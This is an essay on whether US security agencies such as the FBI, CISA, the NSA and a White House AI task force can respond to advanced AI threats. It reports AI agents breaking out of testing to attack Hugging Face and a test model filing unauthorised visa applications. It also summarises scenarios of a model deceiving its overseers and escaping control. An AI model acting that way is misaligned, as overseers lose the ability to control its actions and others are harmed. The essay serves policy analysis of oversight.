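# Are National Security Agencies a Meaningful Response to Advanced AI Threats?

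## Which AI threats are meant, and which agencies would face them

National security agencies are the state bodies that gather intelligence, enforce federal law, protect the homeland and organise defence. In the United States they include the Department of Homeland Security, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the National Security Agency (NSA). Governments built them to deal with spies, terrorists, hostile states and criminals. Advanced AI, meaning general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest capability available, gives some of these adversaries new tools. It has also produced software that takes harmful actions without anyone asking it to, a problem nobody had in mind when designing the agencies. In October 2026 President Trump put his intelligence chief in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, which made it a practical question whether security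 agencies can do anything useful about dangerous AI.

An agency's role is meaningful if it reduces the chance or size of harm beyond what developers (the companies that train advanced AI models), private defenders and civilian regulators would achieve without it. Activity alone is a poor measure of usefulness, because most agencies can point to some work on AI. A Homeland Security warning about a software flaw adds little if the vendor has already sent every customer the fix. An FBI seizure of a server on which a thief is running a stolen model may add a great deal, because a company generally cannot lawfully seize someone else's machine. The answer can differ by function and by threat, and an agency that is good at catching hackers may have little to offer against threats that don't involve them.

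### Three kinds of threat

Misuse is harm done by a person who uses an AI system as a tool. In November 2025, for example, the developer Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to try to hack into about thirty organisations. Police and intelligence services are familiar with this kind of case, in which there is a culprit with a motive. AI changes how fast the culprit can work and how much skill the work takes.

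Theft of models and spying on the companies that make them are a separate threat. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Spies may also want the methods or hardware designs behind it. In 2024 federal prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing confidential files about the company's AI data centres while he was secretly working with Chinese firms.

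The least familiar threat is unauthorised action by AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps by themselves, such as running code or using websites. An action is unauthorised if the agent's operator, meaning whoever is running it at the time, did not permit it. The consequences can be small. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first case to reach the new task force concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The consequences can also be serious, as when OpenAI's agents left their testing environment in the summer of 2026 and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. At the extreme, unauthorised action becomes loss of control, where an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is very difficult or impossible.

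US agencies now have an official term for part of this. In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance for companies that train and test AI agents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to act.

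National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) distinguishes control incidents from ordinary cyber incidents. In a cyber incident, a computer system or its information is the target, whereas in a control incident, the AI system causes the problem. The two can overlap, since a rogue agent may break into another company's network. But if an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, even though its operator never permitted them. This distinction is sensible for investigators because they can look for the attacker who hijacked an agent, but if the agent acted without instructions, there may be nobody to find except the developer's own staff.

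Other official groupings divide the threats differently. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) separates attacks on AI systems from harms caused by misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. This suits a technician, who needs to know whether somebody has broken into the system. It is less useful to the FBI because it groups misuse, which has a suspect, with malfunction, which usually does not. A real event may also fit more than one category in either scheme. For example, a thief could steal a model, use it as an agent to attack a bank, and then find that the agent has gone well beyond the thief's instructions.

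### Degrees of loss of control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions of loss of control and found no consensus. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal covers, among other things, any AI system that operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review for governments, limits the term to cases with no clear path to regaining control. An agency that used the bill's wording could end up issuing warnings very often, while one that used the report's might wait until it could do little to help.

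Stix and colleagues propose three degrees instead, ranked by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm):

- **Deviation** is an event that causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** is an event that can cause great damage or suffering and is difficult to contain, though still possible, perhaps at great cost.
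- **Strict loss of control** is an event of maximal severity and permanence, such as human extinction.

Stix and colleagues drew the line between deviation and bounded loss of control using a threshold the government already had. The Strategic National Risk Assessment, which Homeland Security first led in 2011, compares dangers as different as floods, pandemics and cyberattacks. To keep the list manageable, officials include only "national-level events", whose consequences exceed a set minimum. Stix and colleagues used the economic minimum. An AI event that lacks the severity and persistence to reach it counts as deviation, and an event above it counts as bounded loss of control, which could significantly affect homeland security. Their chart of twelve scenarios from the literature uses economic impact as a proxy for both severity and persistence. The severity scale runs up to $555 trillion,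 with a mark at $1.4 billion that appears to be the borrowed threshold.

The borrowed measure, economic loss, lets an agency such as Homeland Security compare an AI event with a hurricane and plan for both in the same unit. It works less well as a warning, because an agent that has copied itself to a rented server and is doing nothing has so far caused almost no loss, although it may already be hard to recover. Stix and colleagues warn against treating their boundaries as exact, and they leave the gradual disempowerment of humans out of the scheme because it is too uncertain to place. Judging by what companies have made public, the agent breakouts of 2026 seem to belong in the lowest degree, so the case for involving security agencies rests partly on events that have not happened.

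### The agencies and their powers

Congress assembled the Department of Homeland Security in 2002 from some two dozen existing bodies. The part most relevant to AI is CISA, which helps defend civilian networks. CISA can order other civilian federal agencies to repair or disconnect vulnerable systems, but it has very little power to compel private companies, which own most of the country's infrastructure and train its advanced models. It can subpoena an internet provider to learn who runs a vulnerable device on critical infrastructure. Beyond that, it mostly publishes warnings, shares information and sends technical help to victims who ask for it. In June 2026, Trump gave the department more to do with an executive order on AI and security. According to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an entry in a database of AI laws, Homeland Security and the defence department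 are to give priority to cyber defence that uses AI, and the government is to set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity. These details should be treated with some caution, because a machine wrote the summary and AGORA's editors had not yet checked it.

The FBI has the strongest coercive powers at home. It investigates federal crimes and foreign espionage, and its agents can make arrests and, with a judge's warrant, search premises and online accounts and seize equipment. The Justice Department, to which the FBI belongs, decides whom to prosecute, and for hacking it relies chiefly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In November 2026 the department announced its own AI task force, which includes FBI members. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says the task force is also the department's main point of contact with the White House group.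 All these powers are used to trace a suspected crime to a person or a company, so they suit cases of misuse and theft well. After an unauthorised action, investigators can still collect evidence, but they may find nobody who intended the harm.

The Director of National Intelligence heads the US intelligence community and is the president's principal intelligence adviser, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). The director coordinates the intelligence agencies' work and oversees the main intelligence budget. These are powers over other parts of government. The office cannot arrest anyone or search a company's servers, and it does not write rules for industry.

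The NSA, which is part of the defence department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. It may learn that a foreign service is planning to steal from a developer before the developer does. But the law limits its surveillance of people inside the United States, and an American company's AI agent running in an American data centre is very different from its usual targets. The agency also has an AI security unit, the Super Intelligence Security Center, which NSA (2026) named as its contributor to the October guidance.

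The last body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is civilian. It sits inside NIST, in the Department of Commerce, and tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with developers. Since October 2026 it has appeared in official documents as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has no police powers and cannot block the release of a model. The country would still have CAISI without the security agencies, so it is part of the comparison. It also works alongside them, as it did on the October guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* (2026) describes NIST's wider plans, which include revising its main handbook on incident response, possibly with a separate part for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

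The powers described above let an agency advise, test models by agreement, gather intelligence or obtain a warrant, but not order a developer to switch off a model. They may be enough to deal with misuse and theft, but stopping an AI agent that is already acting on its own depends a good deal on the developer's cooperation.

### Who does what in a cyber incident

The United States does have a standing plan for dividing the work when hackers strike. President Obama set it out in July 2016 in Presidential Policy Directive 41, which gives each line of effort a lead agency:

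- **Threat response** goes to the Justice Department, acting through the FBI. It covers investigation, evidence, attribution (establishing who carried out the attack) and chances to disrupt the attacker.
- **Asset response** goes to Homeland Security, where the job now falls to CISA. It covers technical help for the victim, and finding others with the same weakness before the attacker does.
- **Intelligence support** goes to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which pulls together what the agencies know about the threat and where the gaps are.

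The organisation under attack remains responsible for its own recovery. The agencies form a joint group to coordinate when an incident is "significant", meaning it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, the economy or public safety. Their roles are usually compared to those of the emergency services at a burglary and fire at the same address, where the police look for the culprit while the fire brigade saves the building.

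The directive's status at the end of 2026 is unconfirmed. Presidential directives normally outlast the president who signed them, and CISA still built on this one in the draft of a new national response plan it circulated in December 2024. But a president can change or withdraw a directive without making that public.

Even if the directive is fully in force, it covers AI threats unevenly. It covers misuse for hacking and the theft of a model over a network. It does not cover a plot to make a biological weapon with a chatbot's help unless the plotters also attack a computer system, and the FBI would handle such a plot under other arrangements. It partly covers a breakout by an AI agent. The victim needs asset response like any other victim, but the "attacker" may be a program in the data centre of a well-known American company that is itself trying to work out what happened, and the directive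 assigns no lead agency to stop the program there. MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's workshop on AI incidents warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. A plan that depends on several agencies forming a group and agreeing who goes first may be too slow.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The newest body has, so far, the weakest legal basis. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and gave his science and technology adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* (2026) reprints the full text. The order did not create a task force, and the law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that it changes no statute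 and imposes no obligations on private parties. On the same day, the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on model controls and audits.

Trump announced the Force in a social media post on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the defence department's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). None of the four comes from Homeland Security, the FBI or CAISI, and it is disputed whether an intelligence chief should be in charge. Its other senior members include Vice President JD Vance and, according to Carter's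 *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

The Force's powers are less clear than its membership. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who welcomed Clayton's appointment, complained that nobody yet knew what authority the role would carry. Trump's remarks in MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* (2026) suggest little new authority, since he expected the existing criminal and civil justice system to deal with bad conduct. The best account of the charter is second-hand. UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US* (2026) relays, by way of the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, reporting from the Wall Street Journal and Politico, which saw a copy. The Force is to look at biosafety and at threats to water, energy, finance, transport, agriculture and emergency services. It works with the defence and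 justice departments, Homeland Security and the FTC on recommendations for new legislation, and it may consider legally requiring developers to tell the government about security breaches and ways around their models' safeguards. The same account lists David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice as outside participants.

The Force adopted the charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, and set up three committees. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026), Michael leads the committee on reporting and response, Kupor the one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson the one on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a separate working group on the Accord. Clayton said that the FTC or the Justice Department would handle enforcement against any wrongdoing,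 which again means relying on existing powers.

The Force must give Trump and Wiles a report on AI risks within 120 days, or by about 12 February 2027 if the count starts from the charter's adoption. The White House also said the group was established for 120 days, so it may expire when its report is due unless Trump extends it. At the same meeting the Force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Press accounts do not make clear how that study relates to the report for Trump. Stan reports that the members discussed no new laws or rules. That week, however, the four leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate delayed notification of incidents. It is unclear what would happen to a company that did delay.

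The Force's known output since then is modest. At a meeting on 12 November, members discussed how to encourage critical industries to report AI-powered cyberattacks, and Michael spoke of progress on national standards for developers' incident reports, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). On 3 December members met the companies that had signed the Accord and obtained its first deadlines, which are voluntary. By 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and the companies are to announce a process for internal controls, including controls to stop models entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are to follow by 31 January 2027, and each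 company "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then.

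## The case for preparing security agencies, and the case against

The case for preparing security agencies does not depend on their knowing much about AI. It rests on four premises:

1. Only the state can lawfully use force, compel people to hand over evidence and gather secret intelligence.
2. Some AI incidents will be more than a developer can handle.
3. Nobody can improvise a good plan in the middle of a crisis.
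4. Security agencies already prepare for threats whose date and form they cannot know.

If all four hold, the agencies should start preparing for AI emergencies now, without waiting to find out what the emergency will be.

Few people dispute the state's special powers, but they are less useful without technical knowledge, and companies have most of that knowledge. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four crisis exercises at RAND, a research organisation. Participants pointed out that AI talent is mostly in the private sector, and that the government would have to rely on the owners and operators of affected networks to learn what an AI system was doing.

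The exercises also illustrate the kind of threat that might be too much for a developer to handle. Participants played the president's senior national security advisers. They first heard that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody was sure who was behind it. A week later in the game, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents spreading through computer systems around the world. No company could deal with that by itself. But RAND invented the scenario, so the exercises don't show how likely such an attack is.

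They are better evidence that plans take time. Participants wanted a way to find compromised machines, track them and shut them down, and they said the United States had neither worked out how to do this nor built the capabilities for it. Their preferred response also depended on who was responsible. An attack by China would call for military moves against China, while a rogue AI agent would call for rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks, and the United States could hardly do both. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials, so these are largely the views of analysts, many of them RAND's own.

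Seven later games in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, about a Chinese influence campaign that exploited American anger over AI, had a similar result, with players struggling to establish who was responsible, or to choose a response, in time for it to matter. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear threshold at which a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. Chatham House, a London think tank, also argues for preparing international arrangements in advance, because governments can act faster with ready-made options than by negotiating during an emergency.

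Security agencies routinely prepare for the unknown. Matthews reports in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* that CISA's 2024 draft of the national plan for cyber incidents grades incidents on six levels, from white (unconfirmed or insignificant) to black (an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of government or American lives). The scale measures consequences, so officials could presumably also use it for an attack by an AI agent. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China has gone further, listing AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics in its national emergency plan of February 2025. One weakness of comparing AI with other emergencies is that plans for earthquakes and epidemics draw on long experience, while nobody has any experience of a severe loss of control over AI.

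### Wasil and colleagues' scenarios

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) makes the argument most fully. It describes plausible AI emergencies and examines how the federal government would detect each one and what it could do in response. It considers three possible gaps: officials may not receive the information, may not recognise its importance and pass it to someone senior, or may be unable to act on it in time.

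In the first scenario, a developer uses a new model to automate much of its own AI research, which then goes about ten times faster. Tests suggest that the model is almost able to deceive the scientists overseeing it and can find holes in the software that contains it. The safety staff ask for a slowdown, but the company's leaders refuse because they fear a less careful competitor will overtake them. Some employees want to warn the government but do not know whom to contact. The model eventually escapes control. Wasil and colleagues want the government to halt the model's development, secure its weights and gather experts within 48 hours of detecting the warning signs. After that, they expect the United States would probably nationalise AI development.

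In the second scenario, a developer pauses work on a powerful model because its safeguards are not ready, but a foreign state steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and runs the model. In the third, a company publishes a model's weights, believing its safeguards will stop the model from helping anyone make biological weapons. Within a few months, somebody finds a cheap way around them. In both cases, the government has few options once the weights are out, so Wasil and colleagues focus mostly on prevention.

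In two of the scenarios, the company's staff are among the first to see the danger, which explains several of the ten recommendations. The government should regularly interview developers' employees, place auditors inside the companies, and run a hotline staffed by people who understand AI threats. It should also set up an office for AI emergencies, increase officials' expertise, write plans for specific scenarios, hold regular drills, and decide which agency does what. The remaining two recommendations are to protect model weights and to coordinate with other countries.

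### What the government has acted on

The government has since acted on several of these, mostly in part. The Super Intelligence Force does some of the work of the proposed office, and its committees are an attempt to divide up responsibilities. But its mandate runs for 120 days, whereas Wasil and colleagues had in mind something like the standing White House office for pandemics. Emil Michael's planned reporting system for developers, which Stan describes as a source of early warnings, resembles the hotline. But it is for companies, and the people who needed someone to call in the first scenario were employees who disagreed with their company. The White House Accord provides for auditors, but the companies will choose and hire them.

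Drills have also begun on a small scale. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of Congress had to respond to simulated AI-enabled Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan. Such an exercise may teach lawmakers something, but it does not test whether the agencies can reach each other outside working hours. According to National Law Review, the October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA recommends drills and outside auditors for developers, but not for the agencies themselves.

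In other respects the government has gone backwards. In January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order, which had made developers report their safety test results and which Wasil and colleagues regarded as a useful first step. CAISI has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research, and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). No agency appears to have announced regular interviews with developers' staff or published a plan for a specific AI scenario.

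Wasil and colleagues claim that preparedness appeals to policymakers who disagree about AI because they can prepare without predicting how likely each threat is and without affecting innovation. Both points hold for a hotline or a drill, but not for every measure on the list. Keeping a model's weights in a data centre with no outside connection would slow the developer's work, and so would halting the work within 48 hours. A government deciding how much to spend also has to guess, at least implicitly, how likely the threats are.

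### Enforcement comes after the harm

Police and prosecutors mostly act after somebody has broken the law. This is tolerable for burglary or fraud, because society is still there to catch the culprit and compensate the victim. A severe loss of control over AI might leave nobody to do either. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has long argued that humanity will not get a second try with a system that can outwit it. He wants governments to stop the development of such systems altogether.

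People who favour preparation concede much of this. Many participants in the RAND exercises thought it might be almost impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI agent once it had spread as far as it did in the scenario. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. Wasil and colleagues say that the best time to intervene in their first scenario is before the rapid acceleration in AI research.

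The best reply is that preparation includes much more than enforcement, and that most losses of control would probably not be total. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates accidental events from adversarial ones. In an accidental event, many AI agents might, for example, compete for money or electricity and use it up before people could step in. The remedy resembles the circuit breaker that halts trading on a stock exchange. In an adversarial event, an AI system deliberately undermines human control, and the response has to escalate. A government prepared for either may be able to limit the damage in what Stix and colleagues call bounded loss of control, where containment is difficult but possible.

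This answers the objection for all but the most extreme events. Those require early action, which is where the agencies are weakest. Wasil and colleagues' 48-hour plan begins with the government halting a developer's work, but no security agency has a clear power to order that. Unless Congress or the president provides one, an agency with early warning could only ask the company to stop.

### The danger begins in lawful product development

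In Wasil and colleagues' first scenario, a company's leaders make a reckless business decision under pressure from competitors, and the model escapes. Nobody need commit a crime before then, so the FBI has nothing to investigate until it is too late. Critics conclude that advanced AI needs a regulator more than it needs police. The Associated Press compares AI with cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars with dummies, publishes the results and sets national standards, so the government doesn't have to rely on investigating accidents afterwards. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise conclude that governments should handle AI through ordinary policymaking and risk management.

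The Trump administration has preferred the language of policing. Jay Clayton, who leads the Force, has said Americans want to know the government is "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). In his view, a company whose product hacks a website is responsible for the hack, no matter how independently the product acted. The conservative outlet Townhall (2026) defends this approach, arguing that existing laws and agencies should deal with concrete harms and that new rules might benefit the big companies that ask for them.

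An agency that polices AI companies needs laws to enforce, though. The Force's leaders declared on 9 October that immediate reporting of incidents was "not optional", but they named no penalty (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The Force is considering legal reporting requirements, which would be regulation whichever agency received the reports.

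Even a good regulator would leave work for the security agencies. Rules for American developers do not bind a foreign spy or a criminal with a stolen model, and some companies will break the rules or misunderstand them. In Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026), George Franco, a retired Army Special Forces officer, argues for combining civil defence, stronger protection for critical industries, and laws requiring background checks on people who handle the most dangerous AI tools. He adds that an AI-enabled attack could strike many regions at once, which regulators can't do much about, and that communities then could not count on outside help as they do after a hurricane.

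The objection is therefore strongest against relying on agencies to control developers' own AI agents, and weakest on misuse and theft. A political version of the objection is that a task force lets a government look busy without passing any laws. That is hard to prove or refute while the Force still has recommendations to make.

### Treating AI as a security threat may make things worse

Some critics object to framing advanced AI as a security issue at all. They draw on securitization theory, which the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in a 1998 book. They argued that an issue becomes a security issue through persuasion. Someone with authority claims that something people value, such as the nation, faces a threat to its survival. If the audience accepts the claim, the speaker gains permission to take measures that normal politics would not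 allow. A government can persuade people of an imaginary danger or fail to persuade them of a real one.

The Force's statement of 9 October fits the pattern. Its leaders called incident reporting a "critical national security obligation" and demanded it without citing any statute. This measure is mild, and many people who dislike the security framing would support it. The worry is that after a much worse incident, the same reasoning might be used to justify measures such as secrecy and wide new surveillance powers.

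Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells applied the theory to 25 texts about AI from American government bodies, technical organisations and the press. They found two ways of talking about AI as a security matter. Writers who use threat-based language name an adversary, stress urgency and justify exceptional measures. Those who use risk-based language look for conditions that could lead to harm and try to manage them with precautions and regulation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells put Biden's 2023 order mainly in the risk-based group, and they argue that this approach leads to more lasting and cooperative policy. Their method can show how officials talk, but it cannot show that threat-based talk causes worse policy, especially with so few texts.

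A related complaint is that the security framing feeds an arms race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, they have an almost irresistible argument against meaningful regulation. It finds the same framing in the big AI companies' responses to the government's request for views on its AI plan. Clayton gave the official version of the argument when he said, as Townhall reports, that "the risk of not being first is high", because falling behind would increase the dangers from adversaries and being first would make them easier to address.

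This argument has some merit, because a country with the best models can find out what they can do and prepare its defences before its rivals have anything similar. But being first is poor protection against unauthorised action by AI agents, since the leading developer's agents are the most likely to do something nobody has seen before. In Wasil and colleagues' first scenario, the company's leaders press on because they fear losing the race. Participants in all four RAND exercises also thought they would need international cooperation, including with China, against a rogue AI agent, and a government that had spent years treating AI as a contest might struggle to get it. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent problem, so a country that wants to compete has to be good at withstanding them.

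Defenders of preparation can answer that agencies can plan in the risk-based way. Wasil and colleagues suggest writing down in advance the "triggers" that would activate an emergency plan. If officials settle these triggers and the limits on what each agency may do before a crisis, it is harder for anyone to invent exceptional powers during one. This is a good answer as long as people outside the security agencies can see and debate the plan.

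### Rogue AI may be too speculative to plan for

Townhall dismisses many claims about imminent rogue AI attacks as "science-fiction anxieties". Wasil and colleagues' own text gives sceptics some support. Their scenarios rest on five assumptions, including that AI research could accelerate itself, that AI systems could become agents with goals, and that developers may be unable to control those goals. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about these assumptions, but argue that a threat is worth preparing for if it is plausible. However, no government can prepare for every plausible threat. Wasil and colleagues also cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who told the Senate in 2023 that AI could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026. No such attack has come to light, although Amodei was describing what AI might make possible, not predicting an attack.

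Speculation also risks what Stix and colleagues call "crying wolf," which reduces trust. An agency that treated twenty unfinished visa applications as a national emergency would not get much attention the next time it raised an alarm.

The sceptics' position has become harder to defend since AI agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Companies now report unauthorised actions by their own AI agents. Townhall itself approves of the FTC's investigation into such incidents, because it wants the people responsible held to account. These incidents do not show that an AI system could take over the world's infrastructure, and planners should treat that as a separate claim.

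Much useful preparation does not depend on settling the matter. Participants in the RAND exercises identified several steps they would take whoever was behind the attack, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that might be compromised. A government that took these steps for fear of Chinese hackers would also be readier for a rogue AI agent. The objection is stronger against measures that make sense only for loss of control. For example, some participants wanted research into the motives and psychology of a rogue AI agent, and others talked about attacking it with electromagnetic pulse weapons.

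### What preparation might be worth

These disagreements affect how much a government should spend, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance each year of an AI incident that costs $100 billion. The expected loss is 0.005 × $100 billion, or $500 million a year. If preparing the security agencies would avert 10% of that loss, the government can justify spending up to $50 million a year on preparation, which is five times CAISI's budget.

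Some people in the industry would consider 0.5% far too low. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, which relays a report from the news site Axios on companies' contingency planning, says many industry experts expect a major AI incident within six to twelve months. They might mean an incident costing much less than $100 billion. If the true chance were 5%, the same preparation would be worth $500 million a year, and at only 0.1% it would still be worth $10 million.

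Pessimists about loss of control would instead put the share of the loss that preparation averts near zero, because they think the agencies can do next to nothing once a very capable AI system has escaped. The table gives the yearly value of preparation for different combinations of the two numbers.

| Yearly chance of a $100 billion incident | 10% of loss averted | 1% averted | 0.01% averted |
|---|---|---|---|
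| 0.1% | $10 million | $1 million | $10,000 |
| 0.5% | $50 million | $5 million | $50,000 |
| 5% | $500 million | $50 million | $500,000 |

Someone who puts the chance of an incident at 5%, and thinks the agencies could avert 0.01% of the loss, can justify spending $500,000 a year on preparing them. Someone who puts the chance at 0.5%, but thinks the agencies could avert 10% of the loss, can justify $50 million a year. This is why people who are very frightened of AI can have little interest in what the FBI does about it.

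The chance of an incident and the share of the loss averted affect the answer equally, since halving either one halves it. The averted share matters more to the dispute because the government also has to choose between remedies. Suppose that $50 million a year would avert 10% of the loss if it went to security agencies and 20% if it went to a regulator. Because the chance of an incident is the same for both, the regulator is the better buy whether that chance is 0.5% or 5%. People who disagree about how likely a disaster is can therefore still agree on where to spend the money.

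Preparation could also change the probability. If the critics of securitization are right, and treating AI as a security contest raised the yearly chance of an incident from 0.5% to 0.55%, the expected loss would be $550 million. Averting 10% of that would reduce it to $495 million, only $5 million less than the $500 million expected with no preparation.

The pessimists' argument is weaker for the largest losses. With a 0.5% chance of losing $555 trillion, the top of Stix and colleagues' scale, averting even 0.01% of the expected loss would be worth about $280 million a year. To reject preparation here, a pessimist has to believe that it would avert practically none of the loss, or that the money would do more good elsewhere, for example in preventing anyone from building the system.

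The share of the risk that agencies could avert also differs between threats, and the original 10% could be an average. For example, the 0.5% might consist of a 0.4% chance that hackers use AI to cause the damage, of which the agencies could avert 12%, and a 0.1% chance of loss of control, of which they could avert 2%. Preparing for the hackers would then be worth $48 million a year, and preparing for loss of control $2 million. If a government came to accept everything the pessimists believe about loss of control, its estimate of the value of preparation would fall by only $2 million a year.

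## Early warning: testing models and gathering intelligence

A government can get early warning of an AI threat by testing models or by watching the people who might misuse them. Before a model is released, testers try to find out what it can do and what it might do without being asked. Intelligence analysts try to learn what foreign states, terrorists and criminals are doing with the models they already have. Either kind of work is useful only if someone with the power to act learns of the danger in time.

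### Access to the models

American testers mostly depend on developers agreeing to give them access. CAISI, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, signed its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI signed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with weakened safeguards or none, because testers can't tell what a thief could do with a model if it refuses all their requests.

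CAISI shares the work with other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the NSA, CISA, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories among the founding members in November 2024. Members develop tests together and run exercises in which staff play the attacker. NIST and the Energy Department's Office of Science also signed a memorandum in August 2026, but ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes it as covering AI work under the Genesis Mission, a federal science programme, and does not mention model testing.

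In June 2026, Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) gave the NSA its own way to get access to AI models. The order told the NSA, CISA and the Treasury to build classified tests of models' hacking abilities. A model that reaches a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies that get it early. The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the voluntary framework, but it did not disclose the document, the measures or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models," but did not say which companies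 were taking part (Defense One, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

Developers can refuse voluntary testing, and even if they all agreed, it would probably miss two kinds of model. The first is open-weight models, which anyone can download. The White House has excluded them from the testing, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Yet testing before release matters most for these models, because a company can fix or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall one that thousands of people have copied. The second is models that a company is still training or testing internally. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside the company's own evaluation, and a government test in the last month before release would come too late for an event like that.

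### Why judging weapons risk takes cleared staff

A tester can measure hacking ability fairly directly by letting the model attack a simulated network and seeing how far it gets. But nobody can safely measure a model's help with a nerve agent by following its instructions to the end, so the tester has to judge the answers. That takes someone who knows which steps really stop people from making a weapon. Much of this knowledge is classified, and US law treats nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment they are created. The test may have to be secret too, since a list of the questions that worry experts most would also help a weapon-maker. A developer's employee without a security clearance might not be allowed to see the question, the right answer, or the reason an answer is alarming. CAISI's agreements with developers therefore provide for testing in classified facilities.

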